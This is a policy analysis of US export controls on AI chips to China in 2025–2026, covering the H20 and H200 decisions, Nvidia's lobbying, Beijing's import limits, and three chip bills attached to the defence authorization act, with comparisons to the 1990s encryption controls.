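After complaints from the chip industry, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited how much computing power much of the world could buy. A November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it but also set new licence requirements for five countries. Those requirements address, on a smaller scale, one worry behind the diffusion rule, that friendly countries may pass chips on to China. Officials never enforced the diffusion rule, so its withdrawal doesn't show whether it would have worked.

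The US government blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then permitted them in August in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Huawei had not caught up with Nvidia in the meantime, and nobody had shown that exports of the H20 were impossible to control. The revenue share gave the government a financial reason to want the sales to continue.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms a month later. An exporter has to certify that the sales won't delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of the chip to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. The exporter also has to list any remote users from China and seven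 other places, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips before they go to China. Sending them through the United States for testing lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

Under the January rule, BIS would consider case by case whether Alibaba could install H200s in Shanghai, but would apply a presumption of denial to the same chips for an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials could check on them more easily there.

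BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It did not argue that Chinese buyers could get an equivalent chip elsewhere. The rules on supercomputers and chipmaking already allowed case-by-case review when an uncontrolled foreign product did the same job, but BIS added a separate ground for the H200.

Officials didn't conclude in any of these three decisions that the control couldn't work. Lobbying, revenue and relations with Beijing are more likely explanations. Giving way to exporters doesn't show that firm enforcement would have failed. Critics can still count the decisions against the controls, because a policy meant to hold China back for years has to stay in place that long.

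### Nvidia's case for selling and China's response

Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips, and that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group calls this a bet that dependence will turn into leverage. Huang told senators on 3 December that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allows it (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable".

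The H200 policy came closest to testing Huang's theory. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that some researchers expected it to let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same processing power, so those chips added less than 1.5 per cent to the usual estimate of China's total.

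Beijing was one reason the number stayed so low. It reportedly approved imports selectively, warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they had to, and in some cases required them to buy Chinese chips as well under a "70:30" ratio. If that means seven Chinese chips for every three foreign ones, the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would have allowed buyers more than 600,000 foreign ones, so the ratio can't explain why so few arrived. Weak demand doesn't explain it either, given the prices smugglers were asking for banned servers. Beijing's selective approvals and Washington's own conditions probably mattered more.

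The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China helps Chinese developers in the short term but does not change China's drive to replace American chips. It suggests that Beijing may use H200s as "a temporary bridge" until its own factories catch up. If so, the sales would give Washington little leverage, though Nvidia would earn some revenue.

Nvidia could answer that the test was unfair, because few customers would choose to depend on a product that comes with a tariff, a list of users given to a foreign government and a history of sudden bans. The institute itself points out that such monitoring can push a country towards chips it controls. Better terms might have sold more H200s, but they would not have removed Beijing's reasons for wanting to do without them. China's programme to build its own chip industry dates from 2014, and Beijing also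 discouraged purchases of the H20, which came without most of the H200's conditions.

Nvidia's sales to China may barely recover even if Washington repeals a chip control. American software companies did not have this problem in Europe in the 1990s. Once Washington let them sell strong encryption to German banks, the banks could buy it.

### The coalition for tighter controls

In the 1990s, the companies that sold encryption, the cryptographers who designed it and the civil libertarians who wanted people to use it all supported repealing the export controls, though for different reasons. The NSA, the FBI and the Justice Department opposed repeal.

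The industry is now divided. Nvidia and AMD, which sell the controlled chips, lobby against the limits, while Anthropic, which uses such chips and competes with Chinese developers, supports them. Technical experts are also divided. Most cryptographers in the crypto wars thought the public needed more encryption, but many AI safety researchers think the most advanced AI is dangerous and developers are building it too fast.

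Amodei has called for limits on the speed of frontier development because self-improving AI could be dangerous. As Rhodium Group describes the resulting case for chip controls, American developers can't risk slowing down alone, because a Chinese developer could then overtake them. Washington therefore has to slow China at the same time, and chip controls are its main way to do that without China's agreement.

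The lags calculated earlier from Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of how much time this would provide. Even under a deal with China, American developers could stop completely in 2027 for seven months or more before Chinese developers caught up. Strict enforcement would add two to four months, which may be very valuable if the danger is as near as Amodei thinks, but American developers would have most of the time under either policy.

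The chip controls don't require American companies to use the time this way. Companies could use the whole lead to go faster, and many supporters of the controls would be pleased if they did. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic and Scott agree on the controls but want them for different purposes. If Congress had to vote on slowing American developers down, the coalition might split.

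A critic of Amodei could also argue that agreeing with Beijing to slow AI development together would be safer than competing over chips, and that the controls make such an agreement harder to reach. A supporter would reply that Beijing has less reason to agree if it can catch up by buying chips. Neither government has made a serious offer, so there is little evidence for either prediction.

Most politicians in the coalition argue on the grounds of China's army and economic competition. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that she had not met a single American who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in September that denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment was the best way to "outcompete" it. Scissors and Wong argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for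 Congress* (2026) that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

Wilkins (2026) objects in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* that "national security" is a vague name for protecting American economic dominance, and quotes Schumer as evidence. Wilkins is partly right about the motives, since Schumer and others talk openly about economic rivalry. But buyers with ties to China's defence industry have obtained restricted chips, so the military concern isn't just a pretext. According to Wilkins, almost no member of Congress shares the objection.

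The administration is less united than Congress. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for action. Huang resigned in November at the request of Nvidia's board, over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and soon returned. Mollman and Feldman report that President Trump called Huang twice during the absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. The Justice Department told Mollman and Feldman it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, presented Huang's removal as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies.

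### Three bills in the defence package

Congress wants to limit what the administration can concede. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than a standalone bill.

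The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would not itself ban the H200. If it became law at the end of December, the Blackwell ban could expire in the middle of 2028. By then, Blackwell will be the kind of older product that Huang wants to sell.

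The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Nvidia has software that can show roughly where some of its chips are, and it announced on 30 November that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence system. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that early location checks were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to show that a server sold to Malaysia is in Shanghai, but not that one sold to Hanoi is in Nanning, about 200 miles away in China.

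Like the Clipper chip, this plan may put off foreign customers. They didn't want encryption that the US government could open, and some may not want chips that report their location for American audits. Huang told senators that not every customer or country would accept the technology. However, tracking is less intrusive than key escrow because it reveals where a chip is but not what the owner is doing with it. Nvidia says its location software can't switch a chip off. Customers who disliked Clipper could also buy encryption from another country, but few other suppliers sell chips as good as Nvidia's.

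The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. McGuire writes that it would ban exports to China of all of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the most advanced lithography tools that Chinese factories can still buy. Partner governments would have 150 days to align their own rules with it. Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service them. Lewis, who wants Washington to allow sales of the chips but not the tools, would presumably welcome much of the MATCH Act and oppose the AI Overwatch Act.

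In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar bill, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence package. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind that bill and the AI Overwatch Act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were again lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump in the opposite direction during his meeting with Xi Jinping that month.

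By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November the Democrats swept the midterm elections, and the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed broke within a week. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, still urged Congress to leave out the chip measures for the sake of the American chip industry. But on 3 December Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, signalled support for the three bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal, this was the last approval needed before the leaders of both chambers could include the bills in the NDAA.

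None of the three was law as of 5 December. McGuire expects Congress to pass all of them by the end of the year, but the final text could still change.

In 1999 the administration loosened the encryption controls while a bill to do so was on its way to the House floor. In November 2026 the Trump administration also acted shortly before Congress was due to, but it tightened the chip controls, issuing the rule on remote access days before Trump left for another meeting with Xi. Acting by regulation, as in 1999, left the administration free to change its mind. The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom.

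### Which pressures from the 1990s are present

Several of the pressures that brought down the encryption controls are weaker for chips, and some work in the opposite direction.

| Pressure | Encryption controls, 1999 | Chip controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | The typical American computer company made more than half its sales overseas | Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, but tells investors to expect no revenue there |
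| Industry lobbying | Software companies opposed the controls together | Nvidia and AMD oppose the limits; Anthropic supports them |
| Allied governments | The European Union was preparing to drop its own controls | Washington wants the Netherlands and Japan to tighten theirs |
| Congress | 258 House members sponsored a bill to loosen | Leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills that tighten |
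| Free speech | An appeals court had ruled for Bernstein, though it later withdrew the opinion | No one has brought a comparable case |
| Ordinary users | Many Americans got weaker software because of the export rules | Americans lose little, and may find chips easier to get |
| Foreign sellers | Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 products from 35 countries | Chinese companies supply about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips |

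Blocked sales hurt a company less when it can't meet demand. When the government blocked the sale of an encryption program, the seller lost nearly the full price as profit, but while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of the chips barred from China to American companies. Because the controls leave more chips for American AI developers, those developers have a reason to support them that American users of encryption never had. The scarcity also explains why BIS made exporters of the H200 promise not to delay American orders.

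This could change quickly. If chip production catches up with demand, or American companies cut their spending on data centres, Nvidia will have unsold chips and a much better argument for selling them to China. The government would also earn more from a tariff or a share of the proceeds.

Friction with allies is the pressure most likely to grow. Washington relaxed its encryption rules in 2000 partly to keep American exporters level with European ones. With chip tools the positions are reversed, because ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose business to comply with an American law. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and Congress has already had to compromise on servicing. If the Dutch and Japanese governments miss the 150-day deadline, Washington will have to either weaken the control or enter a dispute with countries whose help it needs.

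Industry lobbying remains powerful, as the decisions of 2025 show, but it now influences mainly the White House. In 1999 the software companies also had the support of a majority of the House of Representatives. Nvidia fairly often has the president's support but mostly lacks that of Congress. The president's support may be enough to win licences for particular chips, but it is unlikely to get the controls repealed.
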